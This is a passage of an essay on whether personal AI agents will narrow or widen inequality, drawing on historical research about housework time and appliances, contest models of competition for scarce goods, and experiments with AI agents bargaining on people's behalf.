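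Sharp and colleagues suggest that "public-good agents" could fill in forms and look for benefits that people are entitled to. This paperwork burdens people with low incomes most, and commercial agents may neglect it because it earns no commission. They cite Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as a precedent for widening access to services, although it is not a test of agents. A government agent would also have a conflict of interest, because the state would both run the agent and pay for the benefits it claims. An independent library or advice center might be a better host.

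Public services could also make inequality worse. If offices redesign their procedures assuming everyone has an agent, people without one will find forms harder to complete than they are now. European law does little about this so far. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the EU's AI Act inadequate for spreading the benefits of agents fairly. Lawmakers adopted it before agents were widely used and built it around the risks of particular systems.

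A program for AI agents, modeled on rural electrification, might pay for internet connections, teach people to delegate tasks, and require public offices to accept forms that an agent submits.

### Will cheap access close the gap by itself?

There is a good case that personal AI agents will spread across income levels. Companies want as many users as possible, which gives them a reason to offer basic agents cheaply. Agents that take instructions in ordinary language also require less technical skill than earlier software. Sharp and colleagues cite an OpenAI usage study by Chatterji and others, which found that ChatGPT grew rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, and they attribute that growth to its conversational interface. Refrigerators eventually reached nearly every American home, rich or poor, even though they were never free.

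The main objection is that lower prices can't win over people who have turned down a free product. Chatbots already have free versions, and half of American adults still don't use them. When Pew asked these people for their major reasons, 60 percent cited lack of interest, 54 percent cited worries about their personal information and 45 percent cited distrust of the answers. Only 29 percent cited not knowing how to use chatbots. Pew didn't include cost among the possible reasons. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

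A better product might attract people who aren't interested in AI today. Many women didn't want an early washing machine, but most homes now have one. Similarly, someone with no interest in chatting to a computer may want software that gets them a refund without their involvement.

Free access may not last. One person told Michigan Public about a fear that people will get addicted to AI and then have to pay "when the free ones go away". Competition makes basic chatbots more likely to stay free than agents, which cost much more to run.

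In rich countries, the gap between richer and poorer households in who has a basic agent will probably shrink, as it did for microwaves. Differences in what people let their agents do may last longer. A family with savings can give an agent a credit card and afford the occasional mistake, while a family without savings has to approve every purchase or keep doing the shopping itself.

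## What happened to the hours that machines saved

American housewives in 1965 spent about as long on housework as those of the 1920s. A widely repeated estimate says that housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, as machines spread to most homes, but the 1900 figure rests on a mistake. The estimate therefore can't serve as an encouraging precedent for AI agents.

The early figure came from the economist Stanley Lebergott, who had cooking and washing up alone taking more than 40 hours a week. Ramey checked his sources, one of which was John Leeds's survey of 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. The housewives estimated that they spent 56 hours a week on household work, including childcare and shopping, and relatives and hired help did another 46. Lebergott used the table that combined everyone's hours, so he counted the work of relatives and hired help as the housewife's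 own.

Lebergott's other source was a 1904 book by the campaigner Charlotte Perkins Gilman. She described 12 hours of housework a day, six of them cooking, but these figures were assumptions for a hypothetical example, not survey results. Many economists repeated Lebergott's conclusion that housewives' hours fell by about 42 a week between 1900 and 1966, while Ramey estimates that they fell by six hours a week.

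### What the diaries show

Much better evidence was available. The Purnell Act of 1925 provided federal money for research on the home, and over 3,000 housewives across the United States kept diaries of how they spent their time, usually for a week. They spent an average of about 52 hours a week on home production. Farm wives and town wives spent similar amounts of time on it, and the hours were also similar in the 1920s and the 1950s.

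These women were not typical, and many had more schooling than most Americans of the time. To correct for this, Ramey used one of the most detailed diary studies, by Maud Wilson, to estimate what affected a housewife's weekly hours in the 1920s:

hours = 44.1 + 1.9 for each child + 16.9 if the youngest was under one + 6.9 if the youngest was one to five + 6.1 if she had no schooling beyond eighth grade

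She then put the national averages from each census into the formula. For 1900 it gives 58 hours. This matches Lebergott's total only by coincidence, since hers includes caring for the family and his does not. For 1960 it gives 52.5, close to the 51.8 that a national survey found in 1965. The method also works in reverse, since a similar formula based on the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for the women in Wilson's study, who averaged 52.7.

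The estimate for 1900 is the least reliable. About 70 percent of the fall between 1900 and 1960 comes from women's extra schooling. Ramey could estimate the effect of schooling only roughly, and she had to assume how much schooling women had in 1900. The formula also applies the habits of the 1920s to the families of 1900. If housework took longer in 1900 because more women were carrying water by hand, the estimate would not include the extra time. The only check on those years is Leeds's small survey, which found 56 hours, close to the 57 that Ramey estimates for 1910.

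| Weekly hours of home production | 1900 | 1940 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housewives aged 18–64 | 58.0 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| All women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| All men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Average for all ages, including children | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's hours of housework fell by six in the 65 years to 1965 and by nine in the next ten. Ramey (2010) points out in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* that appliances spread mostly before 1965, so this timing is odd if machines were the cause. Among housewives with similar families and schooling, the drop from 1965 to 1975 was about seven hours, including three on laundry and clothes and two on cooking and washing up. Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum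 cleaners had. The contraceptive pill and the women's movement may also have changed how much housework women were willing to do.

Men made up most of the difference, adding 13 hours a week over the century. The early figures for men come from a few small studies, and in some of them wives recorded their husbands' time. But even if employed men in 1900 did twice as much as Ramey assumes, men's weekly hours still rose by about ten.

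Average housework time per person rose slightly, partly because children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of the population and retired people, who do more, became a larger one. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, find that Americans aged 25 to 54 had about as much leisure in 2005 as in 1900, although output per hour of work had risen about eightfold.

More recent diaries show no large fall either. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked some 6,100 people in 2025 what they had done the day before. Household activities, shopping, buying services and caring for others took women about 27 hours a week and men about 19. The average was 23 hours, the same as Ramey's figure for adults under 65 in 2005. The match is rough because the survey includes everyone aged 15 and over and counts pet care, gardening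 and playing with children, which Ramey leaves out.

### Why cheaper machines need not save time

In Ramey's model, a household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure. It spends its pay on machines and on everything else, and it combines machines with hours of housework to produce meals, clean clothes and so on. Her equations imply that

machine spending ÷ value of housework hours = *c* × (*w*/*q*)^(ε − 1)

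Here *w* is the hourly wage, *q* is the cost of using a machine, *c* is a constant and ε is the elasticity of substitution between machines and a person's time. An hour of housework is worth what the person could have earned in that hour.

The exponent changes sign at ε = 1, so cheaper machines move hours to paid work only when the elasticity is above 1. Total hours of work stay the same whatever the elasticity is, so nobody in this model gets more leisure from a cheaper machine.

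Suppose a couple work 40 hours a week at home and 48 for pay between them, and four hours' pay covers the weekly cost of their machines. The price of machines then falls by three-quarters.

| | Hours at home | Hours of paid work | Change in household output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 40 | 48 | – |
| After, if the elasticity is 2 | 31 | 57 | +27% |
| After, if the elasticity is 1 | 40 | 48 | +13% |
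| After, if the elasticity is 0.5 | 42 | 46 | +10% |

With an elasticity of 2, the couple use almost 13 times as much machinery and spend three times as much on it. They earn the extra money in the nine hours they no longer spend on housework. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only twice as much machinery, so their spending on it halves. They can afford to earn a little less, and they spend two more hours on housework.

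Ramey's data from 1900 to 2005 suggest an elasticity of about 0.8 and show almost no relationship between the price of appliances and the balance of paid work and housework. She treats the estimate as only suggestive, because two things that both rise for a century can look related even if neither affects the other.

How easily an AI agent can substitute for its owner's time probably depends on the errand. An agent that gets a refund without help is a close substitute, while one that keeps asking questions is more like an early washing machine, which needed someone to stand beside it. But in the example, household output increases whether hours of housework rise or fall, so a family can benefit from a machine even if it saves no time.

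### Where the hours went

The diaries show which jobs shrank and which grew. The next table compares town housewives in Wilson's study with American housewives in 1965.

| Hours per week | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Laundry, sewing and mending | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care of children and adults | 7.2 | 8.5 |
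| Shopping, household management, travel and other | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Housewives spent eight fewer hours on food and clothes but six more on shopping, managing the household and travel. Buying bread and shirts instead of making them meant more trips to the shops and more bills to pay. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, adds that many people who had once walked to a local butcher or grocer later had to drive to a large store. Agents can do some of this newer work, such as ordering and paying bills.

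The new work was not much more pleasant than the old. Ramey and Francis reproduce a 1985 survey in which Americans rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Laundry scored 4.8, paying bills 5.2 and grocery shopping 5.5, compared with 6.6 for cooking and 7.8 for watching television. But an hour of laundry was probably much less exhausting in 1965 than it had been with a washboard, and a count of hours doesn't measure that difference.

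Cowan argues that housewives saved no time because they took over the servants' work. Ramey estimates that hired domestic workers put in about eight hours a week per American household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. In the 1920s a businessman's wife told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

This explanation fits families that once had help better than it fits everyone else. The eight hours is an average, and most families in 1900 had no servant. In the diary studies of the 1920s and 1930s, about 90 percent of rural households had no hired help to lose, yet their housewives already worked about 52 hours a week, the same as housewives in 1965.

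The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues instead that families began to want more housework. As appliances spread, people were also learning that germs cause disease and that diet affects health, so they came to see a clean house and a proper dinner as ways to keep children alive. Daminger gives the example of people who stopped wearing the same shirt for days and were no longer satisfied with how clean a broom left the floor. Time spent cleaning fits this explanation well, since it stayed above nine hours a week even though many homes had acquired a vacuum cleaner.

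Smaller households help explain why the average per person didn't fall. Between 1900 and 2005, home production per household dropped by 38 percent, but household size dropped by 44 percent. Two people who live apart have two kitchens to clean and two sets of utility bills to pay, so an agent may save more time per person in small households than in large ones. But household size can't explain why housewives in 1965 worked as long as Wilson's town housewives, because both groups had an average of 4.1 people at home.

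### Homes with and without machines

Comparing years can't separate the effect of machines from the effects of everything else that changed. In the 1970s, Joann Vanek instead used 12 of the Purnell Act studies to compare homes that had machines with homes that didn't. She found that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them. She also found that housewives in the mid-1960s spent slightly longer on housework than those of the 1920s.

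Ramey finds the same in Wilson's data. After allowing for children and schooling, having electricity and plumbing made a difference of less than two minutes a week to housework time, although the margin of error is almost four hours either way. Mokyr's explanation doesn't easily account for this by itself. If everyone had learned about germs, women who still washed by hand should have needed more time than women with machines to reach the new standard. Either women without machines settled for less cleanliness, or women with machines aimed above the new standard.

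Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) had better data for *Appliances and their impact*, because Australia's 1997 time-use survey recorded both what people did in a day and which appliances they owned. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and that some were associated with more of it.

The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson argued that household technology significantly cut women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985. In *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), a reply to Bittman and colleagues, Gershuny accuses them of mistaking differences between households for changes over time. A family with four children is more likely to buy a dryer than a childless couple, and it will do more laundry whether or not it owns one. The dryer could save that family hours every week, and a comparison of households with and without dryers could still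 show no saving.

Gershuny's objection is strong, and it also applies to Vanek's comparison. Such comparisons can't rule out that a machine saves time for the family that buys it. But if most families had kept the time they saved, the national totals should have fallen as appliances spread, and they barely did.

The same problem will arise in studies of AI agents. People with the most paperwork have the most reason to get an agent, so a survey might well show that agent users spend longer on paperwork than other people.

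### Rich and poor housewives

Ramey finds little evidence that poor housewives worked longer than rich ones, though many researchers have assumed they did. In the 1965 survey, housewives in the poorest quarter of households did as many hours of housework as married women in the richest quarter, even after allowing for the number and age of their children. Vanek found no relationship between income and housework among rural families in the 1920s and 1930s.

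Dorothy Dickins compared 80 white and 80 Black housewives in small Mississippi towns in 1943. Both groups spent about 53 hours a week on home production, although most of the Black families had no water supply in the house and only two of the 39 poorest Black families had a kitchen sink.

A family without a sink can get by on the same hours of housework as a family with one, partly because its home is smaller and has less to clean. It also gets less for its work. Budget studies from the early twentieth century show that wage earners ate a monotonous diet with a lot of bakery bread, sausages, salted fish and canned food. Clean clothes and clean dishes were luxuries that many poor families went without.

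Counting only the housewife's hours also leaves out the help that richer homes received. In diary studies from the 1920s and 1930s, three-quarters of the highly educated city households had hired help. These households received 20 more hours of household work a week in total than rural households did, although the wives did slightly less of it themselves than rural wives did.

A poor family that got running water and a washing machine might have spent as many hours on housework as before but become cleaner and better fed. Ramey concludes that home production must have risen considerably over the century, because hours hardly changed while households acquired many more machines. Nobody has measured this rise well, so it's hard to say how much of it went to poorer families. But they started with the least, and an extra set of clean clothes was probably worth more to them than to richer families.

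Time saved could be an equally poor guide to who gains from AI agents. An agent might save one family the fee it pays an accountant. Another family, which has never appealed a refused benefit because nobody had the time or knew how, might get several hundred dollars a month by appealing with an agent's help. The second family would spend more time on paperwork than before, if only to answer the agent's questions, so its gain would appear in a time diary as extra housework.

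### Do people who use AI save time?

The best evidence from the home is about ChatGPT when it was a chatbot that could not yet do errands. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used records of everything that a large panel of American households did online on their home computers from 2021 to 2024. They had an AI model classify 160,000 websites as productive (such as shopping, job search and education sites), leisure (such as Facebook) or mixed (such as YouTube).

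Blank and colleagues measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 among households of similar age and income in the same area. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since losing a job may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to spend more time on job sites.

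Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold and left time on productive tasks, including time spent in ChatGPT itself, almost unchanged. They infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks online roughly twice as efficient, an inference that depends on how people normally divide their time online. When rain keeps people indoors and raises their total browsing by 10 percent, productive browsing rises by about 9 percent and leisure browsing by about 14 percent. ChatGPT users browsed far more in total without spending longer on productive sites, and the researchers attribute the difference to faster work.

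There are good reasons to doubt this. If ChatGPT had simply freed time from productive browsing, that browsing should have fallen as leisure browsing rose. It didn't, so the extra leisure browsing must have come from time the records don't cover, such as time spent using phones, watching television or doing chores. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 percent range for leisure browsing runs from a 1.1-fold to an 18-fold increase. For productive browsing, it runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to almost a tripling, so productive browsing could have changed a lot in either direction. An earlier draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), reported that ChatGPT reduced productive activities.

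A 4.5-fold increase in leisure browsing looks too large when compared with national time diaries. If even a third of Americans had increased their browsing that much, the average would have more than doubled. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, games and leisure computer use rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, an increase of about half. The diaries also count board games and phone use, so the two measures are not identical, but the gap between them is wide.

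Blank and colleagues are more convincing on what people used ChatGPT for. In the half hours when households used it, they spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. But many of these sites were for schoolwork or job hunting, and studying is not home production by Reid's test. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI shortens housework.

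It does show who could benefit. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of high-income households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 13 percent of low-income ones. The gap had grown from five percentage points to seven in a year, although use had grown proportionally faster among low-income households, which started from a lower level. Blank told Stanford's business school that the gains were not spread equally by income or age.

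Savings at work look modest by comparison. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers who had used generative AI in the past week cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half saved almost nothing, some saved more than a fifth of their time, and a few took longer. Saving the same share of 23 hours of home production would free less than an hour a week.

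Agents could save more time than chatbots have, because they do errands as well as give advice. Americans spent about six hours a week on household management and on buying goods and services in 2025, including travel and waiting. An agent that did half of this work would save about three hours a week, minus the time spent answering its questions. But people might also take on tasks they had never bothered with before, such as disputing bills and comparing insurance policies.

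## When agents compete for the same things

Some of an agent's errands, unlike laundry, involve competing with other households. If forty households want the same apartment, and each has an agent that sends a perfect application within a minute, thirty-nine of them still have to look elsewhere.

The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that growth can give everyone more manufactured goods, but not more of the things that are scarce because other people want them too, such as a house on a quiet beach or a top job. As people get richer, they spend more competing for positional goods, and much of that spending cancels out. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

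An agent's errands fall on both sides of this line, and some sit in between:

| Errand | Who loses if one household does better | If everyone's agent improves |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a tax form correctly | Nobody | Everyone has a correct form |
| Disputing an overcharge | The company that overcharged | More people get their money back |
| Haggling over a used car | The seller | It depends whose agent improves more |
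| Applying for an apartment or a school place | Other applicants | The same number of people get one |

### A contest in numbers

Suppose two households want the same apartment, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of their combined effort:

chance of winning = own effort ÷ (own effort + rival's effort)

If one household's agents put in 200 units of effort and the other's put in 20, the first household wins 200 times out of 220, or 91 percent of the time. If both double their effort, the first wins 400 times out of 440, which is still 91 percent, so the extra effort improves neither household's chances.

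How hard they try depends on what effort costs them. A household should stop adding effort when one more unit costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. If both households follow this rule, each of them spends

*V* × *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)²

where *V* is the value of winning, and *a* and *b* are what a unit of effort costs each household. The table applies this to an apartment worth $1,000 more to each household than its next-best option. At first only household A has an agent, and effort costs household B ten times as much. Then B gets the same agent.

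| | A's chance | B's chance | Each spends | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has an agent | 91% | 9% | $83 | $826 | $8 |
| Both have one | 50% | 50% | $250 | $250 | $250 |

Equal access makes household B much better off. It also triples the cost of the contest, because households have more reason to spend when they are evenly matched. The two households now spend a total of $500 competing for something worth $1,000 to whoever gets it.

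Cheaper agents don't reduce that spending. If the cost of effort halves for both households, each buys twice as much effort and still spends $250. By contrast, when laundry gets cheaper, a family with enough clean shirts can keep the savings.

In real contests, more effort doesn't improve the odds this smoothly. A landlord who takes the first acceptable applicant favors whoever applies fastest, and a school that reads one form per child ignores the other nineteen an agent drafts.

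### Parents and college places

American parents may already have been through a contest like this. In *The Rug Rat Race*, Ramey and Ramey (2010) linked 13 time-diary surveys from 1965 to 2008 and found that childcare time rose sharply from the mid-1990s, by more than four hours a week for mothers without a college degree and more than nine for mothers with one. Fathers' hours rose too, though by less. College-educated mothers gave up free time for childcare, and had about ten fewer free hours a week in 2008 than in 1985.

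This is puzzling, because graduates' wages were rising, so each hour at home cost them more in lost pay. Ramey and Ramey think the reason was competition for good colleges. Between 1990 and 2005, the number of recent high school graduates enrolled in college grew by 30 percent, while first-year places grew by less than 13 percent at ten elite universities and by 10 percent at the top 25 liberal arts colleges.

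In their model, colleges admit the children whose parents have spent the most time preparing them, and college-educated parents are better at this. As long as the top colleges have more places than there are graduates' children, less educated parents compete for the remaining places. Once there are too few places even for graduates' children, graduates compete with each other, and the hours of preparation needed for admission rise sharply.

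Canada offers a test, because its universities are closer to one another in prestige and do not consider extracurricular activities in admissions. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, less educated mothers in both Canada and the United States added four to five hours of child care a week. College-educated mothers added almost nine hours in the United States but only one in Canada.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the Canadian figures include care of adults. In Ramey and Ramey's estimates for mothers aged 25 to 34, college-educated Canadians already spent about 21 hours a week on family care in 1986. College-educated Americans went from 13 hours of childcare in 1985 to 21 in 2008, so they may simply have caught up. Adjusting for marital status and the age of the youngest child also raises the Canadian increase from one hour to nearly three.

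In a comment published with the paper, Erik Hurst accepted the trend but not the explanation. He found that nearly all the growth in the gap between graduates and other parents came from households with young children, who are years away from applying to college. He also pointed out that better-educated mothers spend more time on childcare in every country he had studied. Ramey and Ramey replied that a family with a four-year-old may also have a teenager. In the surveys that separate care by the child's age, which end in 2000, care of older children or children of mixed ages increased the most.

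The American Economic Association reports that college-educated mothers' lead in direct childcare, such as reading and playing, had since fallen from seven hours a week to three by the eve of the pandemic. The decline could fit the theory, since officials projected that the number of high school graduates would peak in 2009. It could also mean that college was never the main reason.

If Ramey and Ramey are even partly right, agents could make this kind of contest worse. Even rich parents have only so many hours a week to spend on a child's prospects, which limits how far any household can get ahead. Agents that research summer programs, pursue places in them and redraft applications don't have that limit. They could also free parents to spend more time on the parts of the contest that agents can't handle, much as easier cleaning went along with higher standards of cleanliness.

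### Agents that haggle

Researchers have tested bargaining between agents more directly than competition for school places. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers gave only the seller the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated, and gave the buyer one of five budgets.

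The study used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, as its fair baseline. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers using one of three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than the baseline, and sellers using them got 7 to 14 percent less. Households buy far more often than they sell, so a weak agent might cost them little in most weeks. Selling a home is the exception, since a 7 percent loss on a $400,000 home would be $28,000.

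Weak models also broke their users' rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its budget in 12 percent of cases, compared with 2 or 3 percent for the best negotiators. This happened more often when the budget was small, so it would most often affect the people least able to afford it. Rich users could lose money too, because agents with large budgets haggled less, and some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

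These simulations involved little tuning of the instructions, and the models are now old. But better models may not remove the problem. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested newer models in simpler bargaining games and found that biases and exploitation persisted.

In Anthropic's employee marketplace, agents traded real belongings for real money in four parallel markets without consulting the employees they represented. In two of the markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, each roughly an eighth of the average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

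The losers apparently didn't notice, since participants gave the two models nearly identical fairness ratings. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They ranked the results with all four sets in front of them, whereas an ordinary user would see only one. Some may have cared more about what they bought than about a couple of dollars, but a household that can't tell its agent is weak has no reason to switch.

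### The model or the instructions?

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference in Anthropic's markets. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study of used-car sales by Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests the opposite. Participants wrote one strategy for an agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them, and the researchers paid them more if their agents did better.

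Everyone had the same goal, yet the results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. The wording of the instructions explained 63 percent of the variation, and the personal traits of whoever wrote them explained about 17 percent. Better models made little difference. Ellmo (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports secondhand that people split the money evenly in about 35 percent of deals, and their agents in 14 percent. The stakes were low, since a participant whose agents got half the money in both roles earned a bonus of $2.

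Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Subsidies for better models would do little to reduce that inequality.

The two studies probably got different results because their participants had different tasks. In Anthropic's, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the researchers built the agent's instructions from the answers. In the car study, people had to write a whole negotiating strategy, so their skill as strategists could make a much bigger difference. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, aggression, so other wording might have mattered. If the interview did narrow the gap between users' results, an agent that asks good questions and makes its own plan could help inexperienced users more than a cheaper subscription would.

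Bargaining can also make both sides better off, if it leads to a deal that they would otherwise have missed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over both price and quantity in supply contracts. Pairs of leading models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 91.0 percent for basic models. Model ability explained about two-thirds of the variation in efficiency that the experiment produced. Efficiency here measures the two sides' combined gains, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that instructions largely determine how those gains are divided.

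People may not choose the kind of help that benefits the group most. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a trading game with help from an AI model. They preferred to get suggestions and decide for themselves, but groups gained most when members could hand the bargaining over to an agent. Some of that gain went to the other players.

### People who never had an adviser

Many of the most useful disputes are between a household and a company rather than between two households. Under the contest formula, extra effort in these disputes helps most when the customer has been doing the least. Against a company that puts in 100 units of effort, a customer who goes from none to 10 raises the chance of winning from zero to 9 percent. A customer who already has a lawyer and goes from 100 to 110 gains only 2 percentage points.

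In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and find other customers with the same complaint. It could also claim unclaimed benefits its user is owed, which would cost the public budget only money that the law already promises.

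The companies whose websites agents use can influence whether this happens. They can block agents or slow them down, often in secret. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points toward a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. Under such a rule, a shop could block agents that compare its prices with a rival's.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, makes a more ambitious case. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. Bargaining is usually hard, because ten thousand people who live near a factory can't easily find each other, agree on a price for putting up with more smoke, and hold out for it. Krier thinks their agents could do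 so almost instantly, and that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies. Good agents might become common to everyone, like phones, which are no better for a billionaire than for anyone else.

Krier concedes that easier bargaining doesn't make the bargainers equal. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land for very little because he needs the cash now. The outcome also depends on who holds the right first. If the factory is free to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, however many excellent agents they have. A reader on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favor the rich, because they would have better agents.

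Another reader pointed out that some of the effort of dealing with other people is useful because it shows who really wants something. AI has made it very easy to send hundreds of tailored job applications, so an application now tells an employer less about the applicant. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and contracting easier but also to congest markets and encourage sellers to obscure their prices. They leave open whether people would gain overall.

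Agents may also get worse offers than people do. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled as human offered an average of 3.2 points to opponents labeled as human and 2.5 to opponents labeled as AI acting for someone. If landlords and shop managers behave the same way, a family that can send a human lawyer will keep an advantage.

### A guaranteed agent

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles everyone to an agent good enough to be of real use, even if some people have more or better ones. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidize private ones. Krier compares it to the public defender, a lawyer the state provides to people who can't afford one, and suggests vouchers or credits for computing power.

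This should work well for tasks such as tax forms, where nobody is competing. It should also help in disputes with companies, where most of the gain comes from having any help at all.

It is less reliable in contests between households. Suppose the guarantee raises the poorer household in the apartment example from 20 units of effort to 100, while the richer one stays at 200. The poorer household's chance rises from 9 percent to 33 percent. But if the richer household responds by raising its effort to 1,000, the chance falls back to 9 percent, and the public has paid for extra effort that did not improve the poorer household's chance.

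Krier would give generous credits for healthcare choices and educational planning but none for disputes over parking or lawn ornaments. Healthcare choices are a good use of the money, because one family's better insurance plan rarely hurts another. Educational planning is more doubtful. Credits could help a poor family find a school it had never heard of, but where places are scarce, they would also help families compete for them and cancel out each other's efforts. Krier also points out that somebody has to decide what counts as essential, and suggests giving everyone a basic allowance to spend as they like.

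Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Capping the power of each person's agent would limit the arms race, but it could also hold back innovation. A government that acts early has to guess what agents will be like, but the inequalities may be hard to undo if it waits.

### Matching the agents, or changing the contest

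A marketplace could instead match agents of similar ability, as boxing matches fighters by weight. Anthropic's results give this some support. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The items weren't the same, so the mismatch doesn't account for the whole difference in price.

The car study is the main evidence against matching, because its results depended far more on the instructions than on the model. A marketplace that gave everyone the same model would still favor people who write good instructions, or who pay for a stronger model to write them. It also couldn't give the two sides the same information, since a shop's agent has the wholesale cost and the record of a million earlier sales, while the customer's agent has a budget. And if the marketplace gave both sides basic models, they would probably miss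 some deals that would have suited them both.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of agent as a game in which each person's best move can leave everyone worse off, as when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. They propose mediators that steer the agents toward outcomes better for the group. Two neighbors arguing over a fence might both accept a mediator, but a buyer has more reason to be wary of one that belongs to a marketplace taking a percentage of the price.

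Neither matching nor mediation does much for school admissions, where the applicants' agents never meet. Ramey and Ramey suggest changing the contest itself, either by adding places at attractive colleges or by giving more weight to things that parents can't influence. The formula can show the effect of the second change if each household's effort is raised to a power *r*:

chance of winning = *x*ʳ ÷ (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

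With efforts of 200 and 20, the stronger household wins 91 percent of the time when *r* is 1 and 76 percent when *r* is one-half. When *r* is zero, effort makes no difference and each household wins half the time. The lower *r* is, the less reason either household has to pay for more agents.

Ramey and Ramey see one argument for leaving the race alone, which is that society may benefit when parents put more into preparing their children. A child learns something from an evening of reading with a parent, even if every other child in the class is doing the same. That argument is much weaker for agents, since a child learns little from an application that software has polished. Selective colleges would still have to give up some control over whom they admit, and few are likely to do so voluntarily.

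## Appliances and women's paid work

Housewives' hours fell by only about six a week between 1900 and 1965, but a shrinking share of married women were housewives. *Household Technology* (Cardia 2008) reports that 5.6 percent of married American women were in the labor force in 1900 and 51 percent in 1980. Housewives' time diaries leave out women who took jobs because appliances made it possible. If many did, appliances helped families more than the diaries suggest, and AI agents might also help people take paid work.

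### From a washing machine to a job

Greenwood and colleagues make the best-known case that appliances led wives to take paid jobs. Every household in their model is a married couple, and couples differ in how much they can earn. The husband always has a 40-hour job. The wife does all the housework and can take a 40-hour job or none. Every five years, each couple decides whether the wife will take a job, and couples without modern appliances also decide whether to buy a full set or wait for a lower price.

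The appliances cut housework from 58 hours a week to 18 and increase the amount done eightfold. Their price falls by 8.3 percent a year, while women's pay rises from 48 percent of men's in 1900 to 59 percent in 1980.

A wife with appliances is more likely to take a job because the couple has more free time. Two adults have 224 waking hours a week between them. Before appliances, the husband's job takes 40 of these and housework takes 58, which leaves 126 hours of free time, or 86 if the wife also takes a job. With appliances, they have 166 hours if she stays at home and 126 if she works. Her job takes 40 hours either way, but that is 32 percent of the couple's free time without appliances and 24 percent with them. The model assumes that people care about proportional changes like these. Wives in the poorest couples also work for more years than others, because the appliances take a larger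 share of the couple's income.

| What changes in the model | Wives with jobs in the long run |
|---|---|
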